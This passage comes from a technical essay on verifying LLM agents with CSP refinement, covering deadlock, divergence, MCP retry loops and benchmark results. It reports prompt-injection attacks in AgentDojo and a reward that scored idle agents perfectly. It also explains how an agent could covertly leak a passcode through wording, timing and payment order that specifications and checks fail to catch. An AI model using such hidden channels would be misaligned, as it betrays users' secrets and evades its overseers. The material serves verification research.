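Other checks reject a rule if no tool in the system could satisfy its condition, stop confirmation rules from blocking tools that only read data, and remove a tool from a rule that depends on an argument the tool does not have. None of these checks needs a model checker. The compiler found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for a simulated airline and 7 of 53 for a simulated shop, both from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. When Yu and colleagues ran a second set of candidates with all the checks off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 resulting shop rules could not function. A stronger language model had the same problem.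 It proposed an authentication rule covering all 14 airline tools, although the airline has no tool for authentication.

The deadlock check tests each rule separately. Suppose one rule blocks tool A until B has run, and another blocks B until A has run. Each rule passes, but together they block both tools forever, and Yu and colleagues confirm that such a pair loads without an error or warning. This is the circular wait again, and a refinement check on all the rules in parallel could detect it if the specification requires that A or B be available. DF would miss it, because the agent can still chat with the user or call a third tool, so the system never refuses all of Σ.

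Some rules block the wrong actions even though they have no structural defect. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch such inversions, NOMOS replays its rules over old transcripts of the agent working without a gate. The inverted rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

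With a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Violations were scored with a separate set of hand-written rules that covers many, but not all, of the policies' clauses. Although the airline agent made fewer state-changing calls with the gate, 116 instead of 353, the share of its runs that completed the task without any violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

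The picture is less happy on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails, files and web pages tries to make the agent do something harmful:

| Setting | Attacks that succeed, without → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
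| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The main rule in these settings blocks actions on any recipient, file or address that the user did not name. Many legitimate Slack tasks require the agent to find the recipient by reading messages, so the gate blocks those tasks too. The Slack gate has a perfect score in the attack column, but so would a gate that blocked everything. Anyone writing a specification in terms of failures would have had to list the calls that the gate must allow, and would have discovered the conflict with the rule before deployment.

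### Deriving programs that cannot get stuck

One can generate a system from a description that rules out deadlocks, instead of searching the finished system for them. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) do this in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* with a tool called ZipperGen. The developer writes one global workflow for all the agents, made up of messages, local actions, branches and loops, and names the agent that decides each branch or loop. An action may be a call to a language model, a tool call or a human decision, and the theory treats them all as black boxes. ZipperGen then derives a separate program for each agent by keeping only that agent's part of the workflow.

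The difficult part is telling the agents which branch to follow. In one example, a planner decides whether a plan needs review. If it does, a reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends the orchestrator a result. The reviewer and the executor work at the same time, so the result may arrive first. An orchestrator that handles the first message to arrive would then take the result too early, and that run could never complete the workflow. ZipperGen makes the planner announce its decision to every agent that takes part in either branch, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait for a critique.

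Bollig and colleagues call a set of programs D deadlock-free if every partial run M extends to some complete run M′:

∀M ∈ partial(D) ∃M′ ∈ complete(D): M ≼ M′

They prove that the programs derived from any well-typed workflow have this property, and checked all their results in the proof assistant Lean. The property is stronger than refinement of DF✓, which requires only that some next event exist. A process that could never finish but always had a next event available would refine DF✓ but fail the ZipperGen definition.

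The theorem covers only finite runs. It assumes that every loop ends, and it guarantees that a partial run can be completed, but not that a particular scheduler will complete it. A language-model call that never returns would still block every agent that depends on it, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. For the payment agent, a workflow could put the user's approval before the payment, and the derived programs would preserve that order, but the payment would still have to wait for the user to answer.

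The guarantee also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running, provided they pass ZipperGen's syntax and type checks. In a small test, six models had to divide an arithmetic task among three agents, with ten runs per model. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in every run, but only six of the ten workflows gave the right answer. Most smaller models never produced a valid workflow in eight attempts. The wrong answers came from workflows that ran to completion but misapplied the task's rule for division by zero, an error that deadlock checks aren't meant to find.

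### Language models at the philosophers' table

When nobody fixes the order in advance, the agents have to avoid the circular wait. The standard test is Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they all wait forever for the fork on their right.

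In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) put five copies of the same language model at the table and had them act simultaneously, for 20 or 30 episodes per model. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Players that chose legal moves at random deadlocked in 13%. Identical models tend to make identical choices, which makes deadlock more likely, while random players break the symmetry by chance.

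Small changes to the rules mattered more than the choice of model. Gemini's deadlock rate dropped from 90% to zero when the copies could exchange three rounds of messages before acting, though a single round barely helped. It also dropped to zero when the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This is a classical remedy. In a circular wait, every philosopher holds one fork, and all of them hold the fork on the same side, which cannot happen if neighbours start on different sides. That argument covers every possible run of programs that obey the rule, but a language model that has read the rule may not obey it. The evidence for the model is 20 episodes without a deadlock, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

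For these rates, Hasan and BusiReddyGari count an episode as deadlocked when every fork is held and nobody has two, or when time runs out before everyone has eaten enough. Neither is deadlock in CSP's sense, because a philosopher can put a fork down again, so there is always a possible next event. When the philosophers took turns, which breaks the symmetry, most models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60% of episodes, largely because its copies kept waiting until time ran out.

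A follow-up in June, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), tested newer models taking turns in random order. With five philosophers, deadlock rates ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 to 87% for the much smaller Qwen3-14B, with GPT-5.4 at 53%. After further training on the experiment's own reward, the Qwen model still deadlocked in 90% of episodes.

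That reward gave one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. In a side experiment, the software could not read one model's tool calls, so its philosophers did nothing, but the model still scored a full point every time. This system is STOP, which a check against DF would reject. By contrast, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes and scored 0.83, close to the best model, but none of its philosophers ever ate. Only 6% of their actions were *think*, the do-nothing move. If they went on handling forks forever, they would never refuse all events, and the system would refine DF without anyone eating.

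## How is endless activity without progress excluded?

Failures refinement still accepts some agents that never make progress. Suppose that a payment agent, once it has approval, looks up the payee's account again and again:

LOOKER = request → (approve → CHECKING □ deny → report → LOOKER)

CHECKING = lookup → CHECKING

The payment specification does not mention *lookup*, so the comparison hides it. After ⟨*request*, *approve*⟩, the agent then takes internal steps forever and never pays. It never reaches a stable state, so it has no failures after that trace. Its traces and its other failures all belong to SPEC, so it passes the check. An agent that crashed after the approval would fail, because it would refuse *pay*.

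The extreme case is DIV, a process that only takes internal steps. Its only trace is ⟨⟩ and it has no failures, so it failures-refines every specification, just as STOP trace-refines every specification. Pedersen and Chalmers give the example of `(a → STOP) ⊓ DIV`, which has the same failures as `a → STOP` although it may never accept *a*. They had met the problem in their own software, where the original ProcessJ scheduler kept waiting processes in the same queue as processes ready to run. A check in FDR showed that, with several schedulers running, one of them could take a waiting process off the queue, put it back and repeat this forever without running any code. The fix was to keep waiting processes out of the queue.

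### Recording divergence

A process diverges after a trace s if it can perform s and then take internal steps forever. The third and strongest of CSP's main models records

divergences(P) = {s⌢t : P can diverge after s, t ∈ Σ\*}

failures⊥(P) = failures(P) ∪ {(s, X) : s ∈ divergences(P), X ⊆ Σ}

where Σ\* is the set of all finite sequences of events. IMPL failures-divergences-refines SPEC when

failures⊥(IMPL) ⊆ failures⊥(SPEC) and divergences(IMPL) ⊆ divergences(SPEC)

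This definition needs no separate condition on traces, because (s, ∅) belongs to failures⊥ for every trace s, whether the process can then take internal steps forever or settles. The payment specification has no internal steps, so it has no divergences. The looping agent diverges after ⟨*request*, *approve*⟩, so it does not refine the specification.

In a finite model, a process can take internal steps forever only by returning to a state it has already visited. A checker can therefore look for a reachable loop of only internal steps. If neither the specification nor the implementation has one, failures⊥ is the same as failures, so only failures refinement remains to be checked. Pedersen and Chalmers check their repaired scheduler this way.

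Some divergences involve no repeated state. Take an agent that handles each task by passing it to a hidden copy of itself:

DELEGATE = task → (DELEGATE \\ {task})

After one visible *task*, the copy passes the task to its own copy, which does the same, without end. Each level adds another layer of hiding, so the model has infinitely many states and an automatic search would never finish, although a person can see the problem immediately.

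### Why a diverging process counts as capable of anything

The definition of divergences contains s⌢t for every possible t, including sequences the process could never perform. *A Branching Time Model of CSP* (2017) calls this flooding. Once the looping agent has its approval, the model credits it with paying twice, accepting a late denial and refusing everything, although nothing in its definition allows it to pay even once. Any two processes that can diverge immediately are equivalent and useless, as *Angelic Processes* (2015) explains. *On CSP and the Algebraic Theory of Effects* (2010) expresses this in an equation, where CHAOS is a process that can diverge immediately:

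CHAOS □ P = CHAOS ⊓ P = CHAOS

Adding a well-behaved alternative P does not improve such a process at all.

One reason for the convention is that divergence is almost always an error, so a system that can diverge is normally incorrect whatever else it does. Murray's *On the Limits of Refinement-Testing for Model-Checking CSP* leaves divergent systems out of its analysis for this reason. The other reason is how the theory handles recursion. Every process is a solution of the equation P = P, so the theory needs a rule for choosing one. It starts from a process that may do anything and removes the behaviours that the definition rules out. P = P rules out nothing, so the solution chosen is the process that may do anything. A program written this way would run forever without producing an event, so the theory has to treat endless internal activity and unlimited behaviour as the same thing.

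The drawback is that the model hides everything after the first divergence. For example, two agents may both loop forever after a request. If they don't loop, one asks the user for approval and the other pays immediately. The model treats them as equivalent. A company choosing between them would also have to check trace refinement, which has no flooding and so still detects the trace ⟨*request*, *pay*⟩.

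Flooding does more damage when the specification itself tolerates divergence. Suppose its author does not mind if the agent sometimes thinks forever after a request:

LAX = request → (DIV ⊓ (approve → pay → report → LAX □ deny → report → LAX))

LAX may diverge after ⟨*request*⟩, so it permits every continuation, including an immediate payment. The hasty agent, which sometimes doesn't ask for approval, therefore refines LAX. Allowing one harmless loop has removed the ban on unapproved payments.

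Roscoe addressed this long-standing complaint in *Seeing beyond divergence* (2005). His model records divergences but keeps what comes after them, so LAX could permit the endless thinking and still forbid the payment. This required a new way to give meaning to recursive definitions, which he calls reflected fixed points. The other way to avoid flooding is to use ordinary failures, which record nothing when a process diverges, and to check for divergence separately. This is easy for finite models and is usually what an engineer wants, since specifications that deliberately permit divergence are rare.

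### A tool server that always needs more input

The repeated calls that replaced nested requests in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol can loop. Let *more* stand for a result marked `input_required` and *retry* for the client's next call, which carries the answer:

CLIENT = call → WAITING

WAITING = result → CLIENT □ more → retry → WAITING

SERVER = call → more → SERVER □ retry → more → SERVER

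This server gives the same reply to every request. The program that started the call sees only *call* and *result*, so the system to check is

(CLIENT ‖ SERVER) \\ {more, retry}

and a natural specification for it is

CALLS = call → result → CALLS

After ⟨*call*⟩, the system alternates forever between the hidden events *more* and *retry*. It passes trace refinement and failures refinement, and fails only when the refinement check includes divergences.

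Hiding these events matches how developers use the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the client in the Python kit runs the retries itself and returns only the final result, so the intermediate rounds are invisible to the calling program. The user may not notice them either, because a server can send back a state token without a question, for example to pass unfinished work to a less busy machine. The Python client then waits 50 to 250 milliseconds and retries without asking anyone.

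The official rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* let a server ask for input on several attempts at the same request, with no limit on the number. If the client's answer lacks something necessary, the server should ask again rather than return an error. Roth and McCaffrey (2026), in the proposal of the same name behind these rules, explain that a client may not know how to recover from an error, whereas a repeated question gives it another chance. This helps a client that omits a field once, but if a bug makes the client omit the same field every time, a server that follows this recommendation will keep asking forever.

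Even a carefully written server can loop by accident. The Python kit ties each recorded answer to the exact wording of its question, so that a "yes" can't be applied to a different question. If the question contains the current time, its wording changes on every round, so the server treats each earlier answer as out of date and asks again. Developers can let the kit manage the questions or manage them by hand, but a tool that did both would overwrite its own state, and the call "could never converge", according to Model Context Protocol's *resolve*. The kit detects this second mistake before the server starts.

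### What a cap on rounds changes

Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, points out that nothing in the protocol stops a server from returning `input_required` forever, and advises servers to count rounds in the state token and give up past a sensible limit. The client kits have limits of their own. Python's default is ten rounds, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* gives the same default for Ruby and TypeScript. In the model, the client becomes

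CLIENT = call → WAIT(0)

WAIT(n) = result → CLIENT □ more → retry → WAIT(n + 1), for n < 10

WAIT(10) = result → CLIENT □ more → error → CLIENT

Each retry uses up one of the ten, so at most 21 hidden events can occur between *call* and the next visible event, which removes the divergence.

The capped system still does not refine CALLS, because CALLS never permits *error*. In fact it now fails trace refinement, which the endlessly looping version passed. Anyone who used only the two weaker checks would conclude that the cap had broken a working system. The specification has to say what may happen at the cap:

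CALLS = call → (result → CALLS ⊓ error → CALLS)

The choice between *result* and *error* must be internal. An external choice (□) would require the system to be ready for both after every call, and a client that has reached its retry limit is ready only for *error*. But the internal choice also permits a server that fails every call. To allow *error* only after ten retries, the specification must keep *more* and *retry* visible and count them. "No more than ten retries per call" is then a safety property, which trace refinement can check.

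For payments, the specification must also say what has happened to the money. After *approve*, it could continue with

pay → report → SPEC ⊓ error → report → SPEC

so that *error* can occur only in place of a payment, and the agent has to report either way.

Limits differ between kits and versions, so a specification that includes a number must also state which client it assumes. When a Ruby server talks to a client that predates the new protocol, the server runs the retries itself and stops after eight, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* for servers. A tool that needs nine rounds may therefore work with new clients and fail with old ones. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)* explains that the C# kit allows ten rounds in the same situation. Developers can also remove the cap. The Python error message in Model Context Protocol's *mcp* recommends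 either raising the limit or driving the retries by hand. The kit's sample code for the second option is a loop with no counter, so a developer who copies it without adding the suggested timeout makes divergence possible again.

### Paying again on every round

A retry repeats the server's work as well as the question. Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies* warns that code placed before a question may run again on every round, even though the user normally sees it only once. Suppose a payment server transfers money and then asks where to send the receipt. When the client retries with the address, the server transfers the money again. If the server also has the timestamp bug, a cap of ten retries allows eleven payments.

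This is not divergence as long as *pay* is visible. Trace refinement rejects it at ⟨*request*, *approve*, *pay*, *pay*⟩, and the cap affects only how much the user loses. Asking every question before paying prevents this error, but a client could still send an old state token twice. The official rules recommend tying each token to a user, a request and a short expiry time, but state that these measures do not guarantee single use. A server that needs single use must enforce it. Körbächer notes that this takes some durable memory, so payment servers still need some of the storage that the new design lets other servers do without.

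A tool can also fail to make progress because it mishandles refusals. The first example in *input_required*, from the documentation of Model Context Protocol's TypeScript kit, is a tool that asks the user to confirm a software deployment and repeats the question until the user says yes or the client gives up. Unlike the agent YES, which never let the user say no, this tool lets the user decline but then asks again. The documentation warns that the function in this example does not distinguish a missing answer from a refusal, and its next example ends the call when the user declines.

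### Livelock depends on what the observer sees

The deployment tool without a cap can perform ⟨*ask*, *deny*, *ask*, *deny*, …⟩ forever. This is a divergence for the program that called the tool, which sees neither event, but not if *ask* and *deny* are visible. An operator reading the server's access log can see the repetition, because every round appears there as a separate request.

Agents can produce the same pattern among themselves. Suppose one agent writes drafts and another reviews them:

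TEAM = task → DRAFTING

DRAFTING = draft → (reject → DRAFTING ⊓ accept → deliver → TEAM)

A reviewer who rejects every draft refines this specification in all three senses. The system never deadlocks, and *draft* and *reject* are visible events, so it doesn't diverge either. The customer, who never receives anything, would be surprised to hear it. If the specification says only

task → deliver → task → deliver → …

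then the comparison has to hide *draft*, *reject* and *accept*, and the endless reviewing becomes a divergence after ⟨*task*⟩.

So a specification meant to require progress should leave visible only the events that count as progress. The same change would catch dining philosophers who keep picking up and putting down forks without eating, because their activity is a divergence once every event except *eat* is hidden.

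### "Eventually" and fairness

Hiding lets a refinement check express some "eventually" properties. To require that *deliver* happens at least once, hide everything else and check

deliver → DIV ⊑ SYSTEM \\ (Σ ∖ {deliver})

using failures-divergences refinement. Here flooding is useful, because DIV permits anything and the specification therefore demands nothing after the first delivery. Before it, the system may neither stop nor continue forever without delivering. Murray counts such properties among those that refinement can express. The check assumes that nobody outside the system blocks a hidden event, so a user who never answers a question has to be part of SYSTEM. It also sets no deadline. A client that gives up after ten million rounds passes as easily as one that gives up after ten.

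A reviewer who may accept or reject each draft fails this check, since one possible run consists only of rejections. But if the reviewer accepts each draft with probability one half, independently of the others, that run has probability zero, and many people would say that the team eventually delivers. Justifying that requires a fairness assumption, which excludes runs where a choice comes up infinitely often but one of its options never occurs. Under this assumption, the reviewer passes the check, but the reviewer who always rejects still fails because that reviewer has no choice to make.

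Failures-divergences refinement does not assume fairness, and Murray proves that refinement checks cannot express some simple liveness properties under fairness in any standard CSP model that FDR can handle. These models describe a process by its finite behaviours and, in some cases, its divergences. A specification can limit the reviewer to five visible rejections, but if it allows any finite number, its finite behaviours cannot rule out rejections that go on forever. Murray suggests supplementing refinement with other methods, such as searching the state diagram for regions in which the system could circulate forever.

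*Fair Testing* instead changes the relation to should-testing, in which a process passes a test if success remains possible from every state the process can reach before succeeding. A loop is then acceptable as long as it has an exit. ZipperGen's guarantee that every partial run can be completed has the same form. TraceFix, a tool for verifying agent protocols, omits liveness checks by design.

For a language model, fairness is a substantial assumption. The argument about the reviewer relied on a constant probability of acceptance, but a model reads its own earlier replies, and a long record of rejections could make another rejection more likely. Suppose the reviewer accepts the nth draft with probability 1/(n + 1)². It can accept at every round, so should-testing has no objection. But the probability that it never does is

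(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

and half of all tasks would go on forever.

### Agents without a stopping condition

A cap on rounds guarantees that an agent stops, whatever the probabilities are, provided that each round ends. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, proves this for agents that alternate between calling a language model and calling tools. λ_A is a small formal language for describing such agents, and its loop fixₙ runs at most n times. The proof, which Liu checked in the proof assistant Coq, assumes that every call to a model or tool returns. The cap also limits spending. An agent with 20 rounds and one model call per round, at a cent per call, can't spend more than 20 cents on the model.

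Liu also ran an automatic checker on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub. Of these, 483 listed no *terminate* tool, with which an agent can end its own loop:

| How the loop ends without a *terminate* tool | Files |
|---|---|
| The framework's own code ends it | 300 |
| Only a limit on rounds ends it | 95 |
| The checker found nothing that ends it | 88 |

The last group makes up about 11% of all the files. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of such findings are false alarms. That estimate deserves some caution, because in a manual inspection of 50 errors of various types reported by the checker, code outside the file supplied the missing item in 23 cases. The study's most prominent figure, that 94.1% of the files are "structurally incomplete", also covers missing prompts and model names, so it does not measure how often agents loop. The 88 files have no visible stopping condition, but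 an agent built from one of them may still finish most of its tasks.

In the 95 files with only a limit, a loop can stop because it has run out of rounds. Under λ_A's rules, it then returns whatever state it has reached, and *terminate* does the same, so the caller receives an interrupted answer in the same form as a finished one. A CSP specification with separate events for *result* and *error* would reject an agent that returned *result* in both cases, but only if the model also has a visible event that marks the work as finished.

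## What may a system do with the choices its specification leaves open?

An implementation may settle its specification's internal choices in any way, including the worst. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor, 2025) gives a minimal example in which `a → STOP` refines `a → STOP ⊓ b → STOP` even in CSP's strongest model, although the first process can never perform *b*. People usually want this freedom. A specification that allows invoices to be paid in any order should accept an agent that pays them alphabetically. But models contain internal choices for several unrelated reasons, and refinement treats all these choices alike.

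### Where internal choices come from

Sometimes a specification leaves a choice open because its author doesn't care which option the system takes. For example, a company with two payment servers may let its agent use either, and the builder can make the agent always use one or let it switch between them.

In other cases the modeller doesn't know how the system decides, as with Roscoe's cash machine. The symbol ⊓ then represents the modeller's ignorance rather than any freedom granted to the machine.

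A language model that samples its words adds real randomness. Suppose it asks the user before paying in 99 cases out of 100. The symbol ⊓ keeps both behaviours and drops the number. Morgan, McIver and colleagues (1996), in *Refinement-oriented probability for CSP*, write `P p⊕ Q` for a process that behaves as P with probability p and as Q otherwise, and prove that

P ⊓ Q ⊑ P p⊕ Q

for every p. An agent that samples therefore refines a specification that leaves the choice open, but so does an agent that always takes the worse branch. For a rule like "never pay without approval", checking the worst branch is the right thing to do. It is less helpful when both branches are harmless and only the pattern of choices does damage.

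The timing of the choice also matters. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, compare two specifications for a program that sets a visible variable. One is "always set it to 0, or always set it to 1", and the other is "always set it to either 0 or 1". A program built to the first has a constant output, which reveals nothing. The second also permits a program that copies a confidential value into the variable each time. In the usual models of programs, the two specifications are identical.

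Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment that would distinguish a device whose choice between *a* and *b* was fixed at the factory from one that chooses during the test. A tester flips a fair coin to decide which option to demand. The first device fails half the tests in the long run. The second may fail every time, because nothing prevents it from offering whichever option the tester didn't demand.

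### A leak that passes every check

Suppose an agent reads one confidential bit, say whether the company is about to be sold, and then puts a routine form in the left or the right tray. Nobody minds which tray it uses:

FREE = read.0 → TRAY □ read.1 → TRAY

TRAY = left → STOP ⊓ right → STOP

Here is one possible implementation:

LEAK = read.0 → left → STOP □ read.1 → right → STOP

Every trace of LEAK is a trace of FREE. After ⟨*read.0*⟩, LEAK refuses *right* and accepts *left*, which FREE may also do. Neither process can diverge. LEAK therefore refines FREE in all three models. Yet anyone who can see the trays under LEAK knows whether the company is for sale, whereas under FREE a form in the left tray was compatible with either answer.

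Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. *Formal approaches to information hiding* credits Jacob's work of 1989 as one of the first demonstrations that an implementation can refine its specification without preserving its secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why it happens. A trace property is a set P of permitted runs, and a system with the set of runs T satisfies it when

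T ⊆ P

If an implementation has fewer runs than T, the remaining ones are still in P. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, each of which is itself a set of runs, and T satisfies it when

T ∈ H

Removing runs from T produces a different set, which may not belong to H.

Secrecy is a hyperproperty. One version, generalized noninterference, requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂ the system also has a run with the confidential inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. FREE has four complete runs, since either bit can go with either tray. Let t₁ be ⟨*read.0*, *left*⟩ and t₂ be ⟨*read.1*, *right*⟩. The required third run is ⟨*read.0*, *right*⟩, which FREE has and LEAK lacks. Nothing is wrong with either of LEAK's two runs. The leak consists in the absence of the other two, and a subset test cannot detect an absence. (Failures refinement detects some absences, but only of events that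 the specification promised to offer, and FREE never promised *right*.)

Clarkson and Schneider also consider a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs, which refinement can violate just as it can violate secrecy. Suppose a system has two runs, one that takes 0.5 seconds and one that takes 1.3. Its mean is 0.9 seconds, which meets a limit of one second. An implementation that has only the slow run refines this system but misses the limit. Refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties, meaning those for which, whenever a set of runs satisfies them, all its subsets do too.

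*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement. Refinement is supposed to preserve the properties that a specification describes, but not necessarily the properties of the specification itself. On this view, FREE happened to have secrecy but never required it. McIver and Morgan point out that refinement doesn't preserve speed either. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants FREE to require secrecy, because no list of permitted traces can state that requirement.

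### Removing the choice

Roscoe's answer is that FREE was never secure. McIver and Morgan quote his remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely. His alternative requires the system to look deterministic to an outsider. In outline, as Mullins explains in *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference*, the test turns confidential actions into nondeterministic choices and then asks whether what remains is deterministic. In the tray example, this amounts to hiding the confidential reading:

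FREE \\ {read.0, read.1} = left → STOP ⊓ right → STOP

LEAK \\ {read.0, read.1} = left → STOP ⊓ right → STOP

Both processes fail. An agent that always uses the left tray becomes `left → STOP`, which is deterministic, so it passes.

LEAK is deterministic, since the bit completely determines the tray, but it fails because the test applies only to the outsider's view. Once that view is deterministic, it leaves no choices for a later design step to resolve, so the guarantee still holds after refinement.

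Clarkson and Schneider treat a closely related condition, observational determinism, as a hyperproperty. A violation is a pair of runs that look the same to an outsider at first and later look different. A program can therefore search for violations by running two copies of the system side by side, which turns a model with 1,000 states into one with up to a million pairs. Some rules need more copies. If a secret is split into k shares, checking that the system never reveals all of them across its runs takes k copies.

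Requiring determinism rules out even harmless randomness. An agent that flips a fair coin to pick a tray reveals nothing about the bit, but it fails the test. Any language model that samples the wording of messages that outsiders can read also fails.

### Refinement relations that keep secrets

One can instead leave the choices open and make refinement stricter. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, strengthen trace refinement so that an implementation may leak a secret only if its specification leaks it too. LEAK then no longer refines FREE. For programs with probabilities, *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010) defines secure refinement so that a designer may reduce what an attacker can observe but may not change what the program does. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*,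 uses a proof assistant to formalise Morgan's Shadow, which records the hidden values an observer cannot yet rule out. He derives conditions for secure refinement from it and illustrates them with a flight radar system.

A more direct approach would be to add a new kind of choice that can't depend on the secret. McIver and Morgan tried this and found that it conflicts with ordinary algebra. Let *h* be a hidden bit and *l* a visible one, and let BLIND set *l* to 0 or 1 without looking at *h*. Since BLIND overwrites *l* anyway, a programmer would expect that

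BLIND = (l := h ; BLIND)

But BLIND can read *l* and leave it unchanged, so the right-hand side can refine to l := h, which discloses the secret. McIver and Morgan avoid this by rejecting the equation. In their model, copying a secret into a visible variable discloses it, and overwriting the variable afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. This is also the sensible rule for an agent that writes a password to a shared log and then deletes the line.

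Concurrency creates further leaks. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a stack that several threads can use at once. The implementation refines a simple specification in which every operation happens in a single step. Yet a program that keeps a secret when it uses the simple stack can leak it when it uses the real one, because the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, can make a public variable depend on the secret. A stronger relation, strong observational refinement, prevents this and preserves all hyperproperties. But *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) shows that forward simulation, a standard way to prove this relation, needs an extra progress condition when schedulers must keep running the actions that are ready. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) finds that methods designed for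 sequential programs miss some leaks in concurrent ones because they leave out intermediate steps that other components can observe. An agent that calls several tool servers at once is a concurrent system in this sense.

### What an agent could reveal through wording, timing and order

McIver and Morgan measure a leak as the observer's uncertainty about the secret before the program runs minus the uncertainty afterwards, in bits. They take the worst case over all initial probabilities of the secret and all ways of settling the open choices. If the secret has H possible values and the program may freely choose among L visible outcomes, the worst-case leak is

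min(log₂ H, log₂ L)

For the two trays this is one bit. A six-digit passcode has a million possible values, or just under 20 bits, and an agent with access to it could reveal all of it in any of these ways:

| What the specification leaves open | Enough to reveal the passcode | Distinguishable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 20 places in a report with two interchangeable words each | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
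| Timing | five payments, each 0 to 24 whole hours after approval | 25⁵ = 9,765,625 |
| Order | one batch of ten different payments | 10! = 3,628,800 |

These figures assume that somebody outside knows the code. McIver and Morgan use the term "mole" for an insider who leaks information through an agreed encoding of actions. Information can also leak by accident, without a code. For instance, an agent may take longer to reply when a confidential file is long, and anyone who times the replies can notice. Refinement permits both accidental and deliberate leaks.

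The payment specification contains no internal choice, but an agent that satisfies it could still leak secrets through the wording of its reports and the timing of its actions. The specification's alphabet has a single event, *report*, for every possible wording of a report and no event for the passage of time, so even a refinement relation that preserves secrecy would miss these leaks. To close these channels, the specification's author has to add wording and time to the alphabet and then remove the agent's freedom to vary them, for example by requiring reports from a fixed template, payments at noon and batches in alphabetical order. Many users would find such an agent annoying, so the restrictions make most sense where an agent handles real secrets and outsiders can watch it.

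An agent whose specification leaves it no choices can still leak confidential information through its tools. McIver and Morgan describe a file store, originally Roscoe's example, in which confidential and ordinary files share one set of names. If an ordinary user tries to create a file whose name is already taken by a confidential one, the system refuses, and the user learns that the confidential file exists. This happens even though the store always follows fixed rules. Roscoe's test would detect the leak because the system's reply depends on confidential actions. One fix is to use separate sets of names for the two groups of files.

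### "Correct 99% of the time"

Plain CSP cannot express a success rate. An agent that asks before 99% of its payments has the same model as one that asks before 1% of them.

Morgan and colleagues extend CSP with probabilities. In their version, a process satisfies a specification with probability at least p if it can be expected to pass at least p × T out of T tests. This probability depends heavily on how long each test lasts. They consider a device that succeeds at each step with some fixed probability below 1 and a specification that allows at most k failures in a row. The device eventually breaks this specification with probability 1, however reliable it is and however large k is, because it gets infinitely many chances to do so.

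The same arithmetic applies to an agent that skips the approval step independently in 1% of payments. The probability that it completes n payments without a violation is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten payments, 37% for a hundred and under 1% for five hundred. So "99% correct" means little unless we know whether the unit is a payment, a day or the agent's whole deployment. Morgan and colleagues fix a period by letting the specification diverge after its first n events. A diverging specification permits everything, so only violations within that period count.

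Adding probability to CSP also breaks the law P ⊓ P = P. Suppose P is a language model that writes an acceptable reply with probability 0.9, and a host samples two replies independently and sends one by a rule the modeller doesn't know. In the worst case, the host sends a bad reply whenever there is one, so the guaranteed probability of an acceptable reply falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Morgan and colleagues prove the general result that the probability of P ⊓ Q meeting a specification with a finite period is the product of the probabilities for P and Q.

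### Worst cases over probabilities

McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, combine random and internal choice in a small programming language. Let wp(P, f) be the probability of an outcome f that program P guarantees, however its internal choices go. Random choice takes a weighted average, and internal choice takes the minimum:

wp(P p⊕ Q, f) = p · wp(P, f) + (1 − p) · wp(Q, f)

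wp(P ⊓ Q, f) = min(wp(P, f), wp(Q, f))

In one of their examples, a program either flips the sign of a number *y* or leaves it alone, and stores the result in *x*. The probability of a flip lies somewhere between 1/3 and 3/4:

(x := −y ⅓⊕ x := y) ⊓ (x := −y ¾⊕ x := y)

The guaranteed probability that *x* ends up at zero or above is the lower of the two branches' probabilities. If *y* is negative, the sign must flip, which happens with probability 1/3 in one branch and 3/4 in the other, so the guarantee is 1/3. If *y* is positive, the sign must stay the same, which happens with probabilities 2/3 and 1/4, so the guarantee is 1/4. The worst branch depends on the input, so one can't find the guarantee by picking a single pessimistic probability in advance.

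Refinement then means that no guarantee gets worse:

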